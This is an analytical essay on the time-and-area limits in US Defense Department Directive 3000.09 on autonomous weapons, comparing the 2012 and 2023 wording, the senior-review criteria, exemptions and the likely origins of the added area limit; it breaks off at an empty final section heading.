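# Time and Area Limits on Autonomous Weapons in the 2023 US Directive 3000.09

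## The directive and the terms needed to read it

Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, governs how the US military designs, tests, buys and uses weapons that do some or all of their own targeting. The department issued it on 21 November 2012 and released a revised version on 25 January 2023. One short paragraph requires a weapon to finish its attacks within a period and an area that fit what its commander and operator intended. If it cannot, it has to stop or get further input from an operator. The 2012 text limited only the period, and the 2023 text added the area. The paragraph depends on several terms, some of which the department defined closely and some of which it never defined.

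### An internal order

Under the Department of War's *DoW Issuances Program* (2026), a DoD directive sets policy, assigns responsibilities and delegates authority among the department's components. With narrow exceptions, only the secretary or deputy secretary can sign one. The department has to use the Code of Federal Regulations to direct the public or another agency. Directive 3000.09 is therefore not a law passed by Congress or a treaty with other countries, and it does not bind the rest of the US government. *New US Policy on Autonomous Weapons Flawed*, from the Harvard Law School Human Rights Clinic, points out that the 2023 text does not apply to the CIA and that no government-wide policy covers autonomous weapons in policing or border control.

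An executive order of September 2025 gave the Department of Defense the secondary title "Department of War", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a briefing paper for Congress. The 2023 directive uses only the older name.

Ashton Carter, then deputy secretary, signed the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012). Its stated purpose was to reduce the probability and consequences of failures that could lead to "unintended engagements", which roughly means attacks on the wrong people or things. The directive, one of the first policies of its kind, banned no type of weapon but required an extra review by senior officials for certain weapons. *Decoding the Defense Department's Updated Directive on Autonomous Weapons* (Kahn, 2023) recounts how badly people misread it. Human Rights Watch called it a moratorium on fully autonomous weapons, and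 some leaders inside the department also took it for a barrier to building them.

The directive was reissued in 2023 largely because Department of Defense directives come up for update, renewal or cancellation every ten years. Michael Horowitz, then the Pentagon official in charge of emerging capabilities policy, told reporters that "the timelines of DoD bureaucracy" had driven the release (Breaking Defense, 2023). The official announcement, *DoD Announces Update to DoD Directive 3000.09, 'Autonomy In Weapon Systems'*, also cited changes in the department and in the world. An official news story, *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (Garamone, 2023), added advances in technology to the reasons and reported that the core of the policy had not changed. A further revision has been pending since June 2026, when a presidential memorandum ordered an update within 90 days. Just Security's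 *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* discussed that deadline the same summer.

### What it covers

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) applies to every stage from a weapon's design and purchase through testing to use in combat, and to all kinds of force, lethal or not. It excludes cyberspace capabilities, unarmed platforms such as surveillance drones, unguided munitions, munitions that an operator steers manually (by laser or wire, for example), mines and unexploded ordnance.

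Most of these exclusions matter little for limits on time and area, because an unguided shell does not select targets and a person steers a wire-guided missile throughout its flight. The exclusion of mines matters more. A mine can stay armed for years and explode under whatever disturbs it, so it is about the clearest case of a weapon with no time limit, yet the time-and-area clause does not apply to it.

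### Who selects the target

The department sorts weapons by the operator's role in choosing targets, not by technical sophistication, so a fairly crude weapon can count as autonomous and a very advanced one as semi-autonomous.

An autonomous weapon system is one that, once activated, can "select and engage targets" without further action by an operator. Just Security noted that the Israeli Harpy drone arguably met that definition in the early 1990s. It could detect, attack and destroy enemy radar emitters without an operator choosing the particular radar.

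The military intends a semi-autonomous weapon system to engage only individual targets, or specific target groups, that an operator has selected. After that selection, the weapon may track the target, rank several selected targets, time the shot and home in by itself. One example is the Switchblade 600, an American loitering munition (a drone that can wait in the air before diving on a target). Its operator picks the target, and early versions could then pursue it even after the data link failed. Such a weapon remains semi-autonomous after losing contact as long as it does not select a new target. The 2012 version of the directive required semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms to be designed so that they would not select new targets after losing contact.

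"Fire and forget" missiles that lock on to a target only after launch also count as semi-autonomous, though the definition is looser for them. Such a missile may attack whatever its seeker finds when it switches on. The Department of Defense accepts it in this category if crews follow tactics and procedures that "maximize the probability" that only selected targets are in the seeker's view at that moment. This requirement in effect limits time and area, because the crew has to fire at a time and toward a place where the seeker will find only those targets.

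An operator-supervised autonomous weapon system lets a person stop an engagement before unacceptable damage occurs. It is still an autonomous weapon because it selects targets without waiting for approval. One example is Aegis, the combat system on US Navy ships. Scharre (2023), who led the working group that drafted the 2012 directive, uses this example in *NOTEWORTHY*, his line-by-line commentary on the 2023 text. When missiles arrive too fast for a crew to approve each shot, the crew can let the system fire and keep the power to halt it. Dozens of militaries already use missile defenses with some autonomy, according to CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*.

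People outside the department often describe the same distinctions as a human "in the loop" (semi-autonomous), "on the loop" (operator-supervised) or "out of the loop". The labels describe how a weapon is used as much as its hardware. Anduril, a US defense company, marketed its Altius drone as having an operator on the loop. But the company's chief executive said in 2023 that the operator makes the final call on every attack, so Just Security classed the drone as semi-autonomous in practice.

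The semi-autonomous category depends on the phrase "specific target group", which means a discrete group, such as one particular formation of enemy tanks. All tanks of a certain model would not qualify, however narrow the model. The definition becomes hard to apply when the group disperses. Just Security gave the example of a brigade that launches a drone swarm at a tank formation that aerial reconnaissance spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered to find cover. The definition does not settle whether the drones may now search for single tanks that supposedly belonged to the formation. Confining the swarm to the original search area does not settle this either, because an area limit restricts where a weapon may search without determining what it may hit there.

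An unintended engagement is the use of force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not mean to target, such as a radar-hunting drone destroying a civilian airport's radar. The term also covers collateral damage beyond what the law of war, the rules of engagement and the commander's intent allow. Rules of engagement are orders stating when, where and how forces may use force. Commander's intent is a commander's statement of an operation's purpose and desired result, which guides subordinates' decisions when events depart from the plan. The directive uses both terms without defining them. A weapon cannot apply either directly, so people have to turn them into settings, procedures and a decision whether to launch.

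The department's glossary explains that minimizing failure means reducing the risk of unintended engagements to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives". The department does not aim for zero unintended engagements, and the glossary explains that a weapon that never engaged anything would not be the goal.

### Appropriate levels of human judgment

Both texts require designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force." The phrase has been central to the US position in United Nations talks on autonomous weapons, and Scharre thought changing it in 2023 would have been very significant. US officials left "appropriate" open on purpose. In an August 2018 paper, which the Congressional Research Service quotes, they called it "a flexible term" and argued that the right level depends on the weapon, the kind of warfare and the operational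 context, and differs even between functions of a single weapon.

Judgment in this sense does not require constant control. In a separate note on the Pentagon's dispute with the AI company Anthropic, the Congressional Research Service (2026) explained that a person has to judge the conditions in which the weapon will be used and decide to send it, after which it can operate by itself. The directive's structure supports that reading, because it defines autonomous weapons and sets out how officials may approve them, whereas a requirement of constant control would rule them all out. The directive does require the people who authorize, direct or operate a weapon to act with appropriate care and follow the law of war, applicable treaties, weapon safety rules and the rules of engagement.

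Because the phrase "appropriate levels" is flexible, a commander cannot use it to determine whether two hours of unsupervised searching is too long, and there is no agreed definition of it elsewhere.

Yet if a person's judgment can end at launch, a lot depends on how long and how far the weapon operates afterwards. An operator with live video can call off an attack when a bus pulls up beside the target. Part of the military appeal of autonomous weapons is that they could work where jamming has cut that link, but then nobody can call off the attack. The launch is the last human decision, and it rests on what the commander knew at the time. That knowledge becomes less reliable with time and distance. A column of trucks driving at 30 kilometers an hour is ten kilometers away after 20 minutes, and other vehicles may be on the stretch of road where it was. A larger search area also contains more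 that nobody examined beforehand. Limits on time and area keep the weapon where the commander's assessment has a fair chance of still being true, but they don't improve its ability to tell a truck from a bus.

### The time-and-area clause

The clause is paragraph 1.2.a.(1)(b) of the 2023 text. It comes under the human-judgment standard, in a list of what testing, training, doctrine and tactics have to achieve. Together these must "provide sufficient confidence" that weapons, autonomous and semi-autonomous alike:

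- function as anticipated in realistic conditions, against an enemy who adapts and takes countermeasures;
- complete engagements "within a timeframe and geographic area", and within other relevant environmental and operational constraints, "consistent with commander and operator intentions";
- are robust enough to minimize the probability and consequences of failures.

Under the clause's second sentence, weapons that cannot comply will "terminate the engagement or obtain additional operator input before continuing the engagement."

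The policy therefore requires the department to have enough confidence that a weapon will stay within its time and area limits. Some of that confidence can come from a crew that follows sound procedures, as with the missile that locks on after launch. The directive later uses nearly the same words for a criterion in the senior review that certain autonomous weapons must undergo before formal development.

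Scharre took the clause to mean that the department cannot field autonomous weapons that are "unbounded in time and geography." That seems right, but the text sets no maximum number of hours or square kilometers. The glossary defines "operating state" and "state transition matrix" but not "engagement", "timeframe", "geographic area" or "intentions".

"Engagement" is the hardest term to interpret. A loitering munition might search for two hours and then dive for ten seconds. If the engagement is only the dive, the clause barely constrains the weapon, because it doesn't cover the search. The clause limits the search as well if the engagement runs from activation to impact. The department's other definitions support the narrow reading, since they treat selecting a target and engaging it as separate acts. The clause's purpose supports the wide reading, because an area limit on a ten-second dive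 would achieve very little. Scharre's interpretation requires the wide reading, which is probably the better of the two, though nothing in the text rules out the narrow one.

The remaining words leave smaller gaps. The timeframe could start at launch, at arrival in the search area or at the selection of a target. The geographic area could be where the weapon may fly, where it may search or where its targets must be. The "intentions" are those of two people, the commander and the operator, but the directive does not establish whose take priority if they differ, or require anyone to write them down. These intentions may not be the same as commander's intent, which is one person's statement and which the department mentions separately in defining an unintended engagement.

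## What the 2023 wording adds to the 2012 text

The 2023 text adds a geographic area and an open-ended set of other constraints to the clause. It also requires a weapon to get the operator's input, where the 2012 text only required it to ask. These changes make the clause stricter, but a change to its introductory wording weakens it.

The table compares the Department of Defense's two texts. The last three rows come from the list that senior officials work through before certain autonomous weapons enter formal development. That list repeats the clause.

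| Subject | 2012 text | 2023 text | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lead-in | measures "will ensure" | measures "will provide sufficient confidence" | Loosens |
| Time | "in a timeframe" | "within a timeframe" | None |
| Area | nothing | "and geographic area" | Tightens |
| Other limits | nothing | "other relevant environmental and operational constraints" | Tightens, by an uncertain amount |
| Stopping | "terminate engagements" | "terminate the engagement" | Little or none |
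| Asking | "seek additional human operator input" | "obtain additional operator input" | Tightens |
| Review: officials' task | "shall ensure" | "will verify" | Clarifies |
| Review: limits | time only | time, area and "other applicable environmental and operational parameters" | Tightens |
| Review: non-targets | nothing | design and planned use must account for risks to non-targets | Tightens |

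### A strike in the right hour and the wrong place

Suppose a commander wants to destroy air-defense radars in a valley ten kilometers long and ten wide, between two and three in the morning. A unit at the edge of the valley launches a radar-hunting drone at two o'clock, with a one-hour timer but no map boundary. The enemy has switched off the radars in the valley, so the drone finds nothing. It then picks up a signal of the right type, follows it, and at 2:50 destroys a radar 60 kilometers away.

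The drone satisfies the 2012 clause because it completed the engagement in the hour the commander intended, so the requirement to stop or seek input did not apply. It fails the 2023 clause because it attacked outside the intended area without stopping or first obtaining operator input.

At the design stage, a reliable timer on a drone would have met the 2012 review criterion. The 2023 criterion also requires officials to find a design feature that keeps the drone within an area, such as a boundary in its navigation software.

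A time limit only loosely restricts how far a weapon can go. At 100 kilometers an hour, the drone can reach any point within 100 kilometers before its timer runs out. That area is about 31,000 square kilometers, more than 300 times the size of the valley.

### Whether the 2012 text already implied an area

Other parts of the 2012 text gave grounds for objecting to that strike. Its definition of an unintended engagement covered damage to anything operators did not mean to target, and the commander never meant to hit a radar 60 kilometers away. Commanders also had to follow the rules of engagement and use weapons in ways consistent with their design and testing. One can therefore reasonably argue that the 2012 text already implied an area limit, which the 2023 wording only made explicit.

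*Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (Work, 2021) provides the best support for this. Robert Work, a former deputy secretary of defense, described "bounded search weapons", which search a prescribed area for targets whose exact location is unknown. One was the Low-Cost Autonomous Attack System, or LOCAAS, a small munition for finding mobile missile launchers. It could fly out 70 miles and then search an area of 62 square miles for anything that matched its target library. It passed its tests, but the Defense Department never fielded it because leaders thought the risk of unintended engagements was too high, especially if the search area grew or the mission lasted longer.

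Work explained that decision by quoting the 2012 clause, which mentions only time. He evidently thought the clause also applied to concerns about search area. But LOCAAS dates from the years after the 1991 Gulf War, so he was applying the clause in hindsight. His account shows how a well-placed former official understood the 2012 text, but not that anyone used it to enforce an area limit.

The grammar of the 2012 clause also counts against an implied limit on area. The words "consistent with commander and operator intentions" describe the timeframe, not the engagement as a whole, so the clause does not cover intentions about place. Likewise, a weapon had to stop or seek input only if it could not finish the engagement in the intended timeframe.

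On balance, the 2012 text treated an attack in the wrong place as a bad outcome that the department should make rare. The 2023 text requires a weapon to be able to stay in the right place and specifies what must happen when it can't. Good engineers may have built weapons that way before 2023, but the 2012 clause allowed a program manager to leave out the boundary.

### The other constraints

The phrase "other relevant environmental and operational constraints" could in principle cover more than the area limit does, but it is much vaguer, and the directive gives no examples. An environmental constraint might be a maximum sea state, above which a sensor starts to register waves as boats. An operational constraint might be a maximum number of attacks, or a minimum altitude that keeps a drone clear of friendly helicopters.

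Such constraints make sense because a weapon's reliability depends heavily on its surroundings. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Horowitz (2025) offered the rule of thumb that autonomous weapons are easier to use effectively where the battlefield is "cleaner". He thought it was easier to show that an algorithm can identify enemy ships or planes than to show that it can identify individual people. An autonomous tank could meet many different circumstances and targets, so it would probably need a lot of human oversight and a narrower set of missions.

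How much the phrase tightens the policy depends on whether anyone writes the constraints down. If the developers of a naval drone specify a maximum sea state, the drone must stop or obtain input when the water gets rougher than that, just as it must when the timeframe ends. Without a specified maximum, nobody can tell whether the drone has exceeded it. The directive does not identify who judges which constraints are "relevant."

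### "Seek" and "obtain"

A weapon can seek input just by sending a message, so the 2012 clause, read literally, lets it continue without a reply. Suppose the drone's hour runs out, it requests permission to continue, and jamming blocks the reply. The drone has sought input, so it may carry on. The drafters can hardly have wanted this, because a request is pointless if silence counts as permission.

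The 2023 text requires the weapon to "obtain" further operator input before continuing an engagement, whereas the 2012 text required it only to "seek" that input. A drone that receives no answer must therefore terminate the engagement. This stricter requirement applies in the conditions where the military most wants autonomy. Horowitz cited the war in Ukraine, where electronic warfare can disrupt remotely piloted systems, as evidence that militaries need AI-enabled weapons. Under such heavy jamming, an operator may be unable to extend an engagement. The change of verb may also partly make up for the removal of a separate 2012 sentence on lost communications.

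The clause still does not specify what the input must contain. The natural reading is a decision to continue, perhaps with a new time limit or a corrected location. The word "additional", which appears in both versions, suggests new input during the mission, so permission given before launch to continue past the limit probably would not count.

The 2023 directive also drops the word "human" before "operator". This does not change the meaning, because the Department of Defense now defines an operator as "a person who operates a platform or weapon system", so a second computer cannot grant the extension.

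### From "ensure" to "sufficient confidence"

In the 2012 text, testing, training, doctrine and tactics "will ensure" that weapons meet the clause. The 2023 text replaces "will ensure" with "will provide sufficient confidence". Scharre called the new language "a softer requirement". Human Rights Watch (2023) also judged it weaker, and noted that "sufficient confidence" appears six times in the 2023 text and never in the 2012 text.

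They are clearly right about the wording. "Sufficient confidence" allows some chance that a weapon will overrun its limits, which "ensure" does not, and the directive sets no threshold for how much confidence is sufficient.

It is less clear how much the department gave up in practice, because the 2012 text demanded that testing ensure a weapon never strays, and no test program can do that. Suppose a drone stays inside its area on all 300 of its test flights. If the flights were independent and resembled real missions, the testers can be about 95 percent confident that it will stray on fewer than one flight in a hundred, but they can't conclude that it will never stray. The 2023 text is closer to what testers actually do.

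The change makes it harder to hold a program to the standard. A single overrun shows that a program has not met the "ensure" requirement, but under "sufficient confidence" its managers can reply that one overrun in 500 flights is within what they expected.

The 2023 directive keeps the firmer wording in its section on testing, which still begins with measures "to ensure" that weapons function as anticipated and are robust enough to minimize failures. Those are two of the three results in the policy list. The section omits the third, finishing engagements within the intended time and area limits, as did the equivalent 2012 passage. "To ensure" therefore still applies to the other two results but not to time and area. This difference may well be an accident of drafting.

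The 2012 text put the whole clause in one sentence, so "ensure" governed the fallback too. The 2023 text gives the fallback its own sentence, which begins "If unable to do so, the systems will terminate the engagement". Read alone, that sentence sets a requirement that "sufficient confidence" does not qualify. The department would then need only sufficient confidence that a weapon will finish within its time and area limits, but would have to build every weapon to stop or obtain input when it can't. That division would be sensible, but the sentence still belongs to a list that "sufficient confidence" introduces, so the phrase may qualify the fallback as well.

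Human Rights Watch was also concerned that "will" had replaced "shall" in the directive, since "shall" signals a legal obligation. A Pentagon official told civil society groups at a briefing that the change was unintentional and followed a rule in the department's style guide against using "shall". The change does not affect the lead-in to the policy list, which already used "will" in 2012.

### The senior-review list

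The senior-review list repeats the policy clause but has "applicable" instead of "relevant" and "parameters" instead of "constraints". "Applicable" may suggest limits that somebody has already set, while "relevant" calls for a judgment about which limits matter. A parameter can be any adjustable setting, whereas a constraint is a restriction. "Parameters" would fit the timing of the review, since officials examine the design before anyone has planned a mission. They can check that the weapon accepts a boundary without knowing where the boundary will be. But nobody seems to have explained the changes in wording, and it would be unwise to infer much from them.

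The 2023 text changes the senior officials' task from "ensure" to "verify". This looks like a clarification, since three officials reading a design file can check whether the design has the required features but cannot make the weapon work as intended. "Verify" is also firmer than "provide sufficient confidence", so the clause is stricter for weapons that go through senior review than for those that do not.

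The next item on the 2023 list has no counterpart in the 2012 text. It requires officials to verify that the weapon's design and concept of employment, taken together, account for "risks to non-targets, consistent with commander and operator intent". A concept of employment is a plan for how forces will use the weapon. Scharre called this an important addition, because much of the concern about autonomous weapons is that they will attack something other than the intended target.

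The new criterion covers a danger that the area limit does not. If the valley also contains a civilian weather radar, the drone could attack it without leaving the valley. Under the new criterion, officials have to ask how the drone tells the two kinds of radar apart, or what the unit does before launch to make sure no weather radar is inside the boundary.

Because the criterion covers design and planned use together, strength in one can make up for weakness in the other. Work's history gives the example of CAPTOR, a Cold War torpedo moored in deep water that launched itself when it detected a hostile submarine. It ignored surface ships, it operated where there were no civilian objects, and friendly submarines knew where it was. Work rated the risk of an unintended engagement as extremely low. CAPTOR was a mine, so the directive would not cover it, but the same reasoning could help a weapon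 with fairly crude sensors pass review if its users kept it to empty waters.

The criterion also bears on another complaint from Human Rights Watch. The 2012 text defined an unintended engagement as force "resulting in damage to" people or objects that operators did not intend to target, and the 2023 text changed this to force "against" them. Human Rights Watch feared that the policy would now overlook harm to things near a target, but the Pentagon official at the briefing said the change was meant to broaden the term. The fear seems overstated, since the new definition still includes unacceptable collateral damage, and a "risk to non-targets" can come from force aimed elsewhere. However, "accounts for" is a weak requirement, because a developer could meet it by describing a risk and explaining why it is tolerable.

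### Whether the directive now forbids unbounded weapons

The 2023 text supports Scharre's conclusion that the department cannot field unbounded autonomous weapons. It is slightly stricter than his summary because it requires limits on both time and area. A drone with a two-hour timer but no geographic boundary does not meet this requirement, and neither does a robotic gun that guards one spot indefinitely.

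Physical limits alone do not satisfy the clause. Every drone has limited fuel, but the clause requires limits consistent with what the commander and operator intended. A fuel limit is enough only if they were willing to let the drone attack anywhere within its range. A commander who intended a very large area could still satisfy the clause.

Horowitz, whose office rewrote the directive, seems at first to contradict Scharre, writing in 2025 that it prohibits no type of autonomous weapon. He made much the same point while in office, in an interview published as CSIS's *The State of DOD AI and Autonomy Policy* (2024). Kahn likewise found that the policy neither bans nor permits any specific type of system.

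Yet Horowitz also explained that an autonomous weapon that could not comply with the law of war would fail the legal review. By the same reasoning, a weapon that could not stay within limits on time and area would fail that criterion. The directive excludes no category of weapon in advance, but it requires each weapon to meet certain conditions, including limits on time and area. On this reading, the two positions are compatible.

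The department's claim that the core of the directive did not change is harder to assess, because the department never defined the core. If it meant the standard of human judgment and the senior review, the claim is accurate. An official quoted by Garamone called the update "a clarification, not a major change". Horowitz described "relatively minor clarifications and refinements" to reporters on the day of release, according to C4ISRNET (2023). Both were describing the whole document. Even Scharre thought the most significant clarification was the new definition of a specific target group, not the area limit.

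Horowitz later wrote that several of the directive's requirements "make explicit" criteria that weapons developers should already be meeting. The department may have seen the area limit that way, but it is a new requirement in the clause. Human Rights Watch thought the directive inadequate overall but singled out the added constraints as a "positive development".

### Where the area limit came from

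No drafting record for the 2023 text appears to be public, and officials' public accounts of the revision do not explain why the drafters added an area limit. At the civil society briefing, five days after the release, the Pentagon official explained several other edits. For instance, the drafters had deleted some uses of "control", partly because the word raised questions about how it differed from "judgment". Human Rights Watch's account of the briefing includes no reason for the area limit. In the CSIS interview, Horowitz called the revision "mostly a good governance move", intended to clarify what the policy did and didn't allow.

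The idea appeared in public before 2023, at first separately from the directive's time limit. In a March 2018 paper for the United Nations weapons talks, the United States (2018) cited the 2012 clause when discussing mechanisms that make weapons destroy or deactivate themselves. That August it submitted *Human-Machine Interaction in the Development, Deployment and Use of Emerging Technologies* (2018), which justified the time limit on the grounds that even an attack on an authorized target could be unintended if the facts changed after authorization, for example because the two sides had negotiated a cease-fire.

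The August paper also discussed geography, but under a different heading and without referring to the clause. Its example was a weapon programmed to operate only inside an enemy headquarters complex, and the United States compared its use to artillery fire against an area of land. The following year, the US paper *Implementing International Humanitarian Law in the Use of Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2019) again described using a weapon against an area that was itself a military objective. In these examples, the boundary helps define a lawful target. The 2023 limit is more general because it also applies to areas that contain civilians or nothing of military value.

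One of Work's 2021 principles would allow a weapon to complete an attack alone, once a person has started it, within "legal, ethical, operational, spatial, and temporal bounds". Another refers to "temporal and spatial parameters", and the 2023 review criterion also uses the word "parameters". Work thanked both Horowitz and Scharre for comments on his draft. Horowitz joined the Pentagon in April 2022, and his office rewrote the directive. The wording could plausibly have passed from the paper to the directive through him, but the evidence is circumstantial and "parameters" is a common word in the military.

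The closest match among these papers is *Principles and Good Practices on Emerging Technologies* (2022). The United States, Australia, Canada, Japan, South Korea and the United Kingdom first proposed it at the March 2022 session of the UN talks, and the formal version is dated 8 August. To prevent unintended engagements, the six countries suggested limiting the "duration, geographical scope, and scale" of a weapon's operation, among other measures. They also wanted developers to consider the risk of civilian casualties when designing a weapon, which resembles the new criterion on non-targets.

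The six countries listed limits on time and area as measures that states "can" take, whereas the directive requires them. The countries also applied the limits to the weapon's operation, which plainly includes searching for a target. The directive limits only "engagements", so it is unclear whether the clause covers the search.

The 2022 proposal may not have been the source, though. Breaking Defense reported some details of the coming revision in May 2022, two months after the March session, and no public document shows which text included the area limit first. The directive's drafters could have taken the limit from the proposal, the proposal's American contributors could have taken it from a draft of the directive, or officials could have written the same idea into both.

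## Who sets the limits, from design to launch

The commander and the operator choose how long and over how large an area a weapon may search on a given mission. Others have already decided what limits the weapon can accept, what its approved uses are and how crews must handle it. The 2023 directive assigns duties at each stage, but it doesn't require anyone to set a numerical time or area limit before the mission.

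### Designing a weapon that can hold a limit

The military departments (Army, Navy and Air Force), Special Operations Command and the defense agencies design the weapons. They decide whether a drone has a timer, whether its software accepts a map boundary, how precisely a unit can draw that boundary and whether anyone can change it during flight. A commander can't confine a drone to one valley if its software accepts only circles 50 kilometers across.

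These decisions leave a record of requirements, specifications and test plans. The Department of Defense makes the under secretary for research and engineering responsible for overseeing "concrete, testable requirements" for every part of a weapon that does not use AI. That would normally include a timer and a map boundary, so a program should have a written requirement that testers can check, such as that a drone breaks off within five seconds of its time limit. But the directive does not set how strict the requirement must be, so one program could require a boundary accurate to 50 meters and another only to five kilometers.

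### The two senior reviews

Unless an exemption applies, three officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development: the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. For the largest programs, formal development begins at "Milestone B", the decision to start full-scale engineering. For others, it begins after the preliminary design review. Laboratory research and early field experiments come earlier, and Horowitz told reporters that the directive does not cover them, according to Breaking Defense's *DoD’s clarified AI policy flashes ‘green light’ for robotic weapons*.

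The organization developing the weapon sends its request to the under secretary for policy. The three officials must verify seven criteria, including the one on time and area. A working group supports them, with staff from the policy, research, acquisition, legal, testing, AI and Joint Staff offices. The officials check the design for features such as a timer and a boundary, but they do not have to decide how large the boundary may be.

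Officials could set time and area limits when they approve a weapon. The directive refers to "the scope of what was previously approved", which implies that an approval covers only some uses. For example, officials could approve a radar-hunting drone for searches of up to two hours over thinly populated country, and commanders would have to stay within those limits. Nothing requires an approval to be so specific, and the department does not publicly discuss its reviews of particular weapons.

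A second approval comes before fielding, and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replaces the research official at this stage. This approval also has seven criteria, but they do not include the time-and-area criterion. The 2012 list for this stage omitted it too.

The gap is strange because the weapon has been built and flown in tests by this point, so the officials could look at how often it exceeded its limits. The list instead covers training, safety, cybersecurity, test results, the operator's controls, AI ethics and the legal review. The closest item requires testing to assess the weapon's performance and reliability under realistic conditions. An official could reasonably use that item to request data on overruns, since the general clause calls for testing to provide confidence that the weapon will stay within its limits, but could also complete the checklist without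 requesting the data. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman take part in both reviews, which helps only if the same people still hold those posts several years later. The omission may be an oversight that the drafters carried forward from 2012.

### Doctrine, training and rules of engagement

The services write the tactics and procedures for each weapon and certify that its operators are properly trained. The chairman of the Joint Chiefs publishes doctrine for all the services. A manual might forbid searches over towns, or tell crews to keep the boundary ten kilometers from friendly troops. Rules of engagement can narrow the limits further, such as by requiring a general's permission for any search longer than an hour. The manuals, training certificates and orders form the record at this stage, although the military usually keeps rules of engagement classified.

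According to Just Security, only doctrine and policy prevent fully autonomous use of some weapons. Such limits are easy to loosen because rewriting a procedure takes far less effort than redesigning a drone. The 2023 directive addresses part of this risk by requiring combatant commanders, who lead US forces in a region or for a function such as special operations, to ensure that nobody uses or modifies a weapon in a way that requires senior review without first getting approval through that review. A commander therefore can't let a semi-autonomous drone start choosing its own targets just because the software allows it.

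### Commander and operator

Combatant commanders must also use each weapon in a manner consistent with its design, testing, training and approval. If testers have tried a drone only in areas of 100 square kilometers, sending it to search 5,000 would be hard to defend under that rule. The commander and operator still have a lot of choice within the rule when they set the actual time and area for a mission.

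The clause does not specify which commander it means, and the directive defines "operator" but not "commander". It could be a four-star officer setting limits for a whole theater or a captain setting them for one launch. The directive does not prevent a fairly junior officer from choosing wide limits, though the rules of engagement or a higher order may reserve that decision for someone more senior.

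The directive also leaves open what happens if the commander and operator disagree. Say a commander wants a drone to search a whole valley for an hour, but the operator has just seen refugees on the northern road and enters only the southern half. The clause refers to "commander and operator intentions", and the word "and" suggests that an attack has to fit both. On that reading the narrower limit always applies, so the drone may attack only in the southern half. If the operator had instead entered a larger area than the commander wanted, an attack in the extra part would break the clause. This reading seems better than letting the commander's order settle the matter, as military hierarchy suggests, because the clause would then hardly need to mention the operator. The text does not confirm it, however.

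The written record is thinnest here because nobody has to write down the intended time and area. The 2023 text does require systems to be designed so that the relevant personnel can audit their technologies and data sources, and logging the boundary the operator entered would be an obvious way to comply. Such a log would record the drone's settings, but not whether the commander had agreed to them.

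### Weapons that skip senior review

The 2023 text exempts four kinds of weapon from both senior reviews, according to how the military intends to use them:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no autonomous mode;
- operator-supervised weapons that defend bases or crewed platforms against "time-critical or saturation attacks" and target only objects;
- operator-supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles or vessels and target only objects;
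- autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against objects, which could include some jammers.

The time-and-area clause still applies to exempt weapons, because it covers every autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon within the directive's scope. The services may support only weapons that are consistent with the directive's standards, but no senior official has to verify that an exempt weapon meets this particular standard. The director of operational test and evaluation assesses whether programs that the office oversees have undergone rigorous testing, which might reveal a problem. Acquisition rules must also require programs to document why a weapon is exempt. That document records the weapon's intended use but need not include any limit on time or area.

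This probably matters little for missile defense, because the exemption itself roughly limits area and time. It covers only "local defense" against sudden or massed attacks. A battery guarding an airfield stays beside the airfield, and its engagements last about as long as the attack.

The exemption for defending uncrewed vehicles has neither of those restrictions. If an armed robot boat crosses 500 kilometers of sea, the area it defends moves with it for the whole voyage. Zachary Kallenborn, a policy fellow at George Mason University, told Breaking Defense that the word "defending" was "doing a ton of work", because almost any weapon on a drone in enemy territory could count as defending the drone. He imagined a robot dog that carries supplies, has an autonomous cannon for protection, and could fight if it wandered near an enemy tank formation. The exemption would not let the robot target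 people, though tanks generally have crews inside, and an operator would still have to supervise it and be able to stop it.

An area limit would be very useful for Kallenborn's robot because it would determine how close to the tanks the robot may fight. But only the service that built the robot would have to make sure it had such a limit.

### When a change requires a new review

The services need new approvals for a modified weapon, before development and again before fielding, if it differs "substantially" from the version officials approved in its algorithms, missions, operational environments, targets or the countermeasures it is likely to meet. The table applies this test to a radar-hunting drone that officials have approved for one-hour searches of empty desert.

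| Change | New senior review? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| New software also recognizes missile launchers | Very probably | New algorithm and new targets |
| Routine retraining on recent radar signals | Unclear | Depends on whether the algorithm differs "substantially" |
| Use at the edge of a city | Probably | New operational environment |
| Enemy adopts convincing decoys | Possibly | Depends on what countermeasures the officials expected |
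| Search area ten times larger, still empty desert | Probably not, unless the approval set a maximum | Area is not on the list |
| Six-hour search in place of one hour | Probably not, unless the approval set a maximum | Duration is not on the list |

A much larger search area would not by itself require a new review, which is surprising because the risk can grow roughly in proportion to the area. If every 100 square kilometers contain two civilian transmitters that resemble military radars, and the drone has a 1 percent chance of attacking each one it comes across, a search of 100 square kilometers has about a 2 percent chance of at least one wrong attack. A search of 1,000 square kilometers with the same drone, software and kind of terrain has about an 18 percent chance.

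A larger area can still lead to a review indirectly. If it includes a town, the operational environment has changed. If officials approved the drone to protect one air corridor and it now searches for radars across a province, its mission has arguably changed too. And if the original approval set a maximum area, combatant commanders could not send the drone beyond it, because the approval would not cover that use. This is a good reason for officials to write such maximums into their approvals.

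The directive is also ambiguous about whether an unmodified weapon needs a new review when it moves to a new environment. The review rules refer to "modified versions" and variants of approved weapons, so a program manager could argue that moving an identical drone from desert to city creates no new version. That argument looks weak because the list of changes includes intended environments and missions, which can change even if the drone doesn't. The services must separately monitor for changes in a weapon's environment that call for more testing, so a move to the city could require new tests even if it required no new review.

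The directive leaves open who decides whether a difference is substantial. A service can ask the working group for advice but does not have to. In 2022, CSIS warned that a new review for each software update could become an "insurmountable" barrier. It suggested that officials approve a process for retraining and testing the software, and list in advance the new features that would require another review. The 2023 text instead relies on the word "substantially," which allows routine updates without another review but leaves the services a lot of discretion.

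### What is known about past reviews

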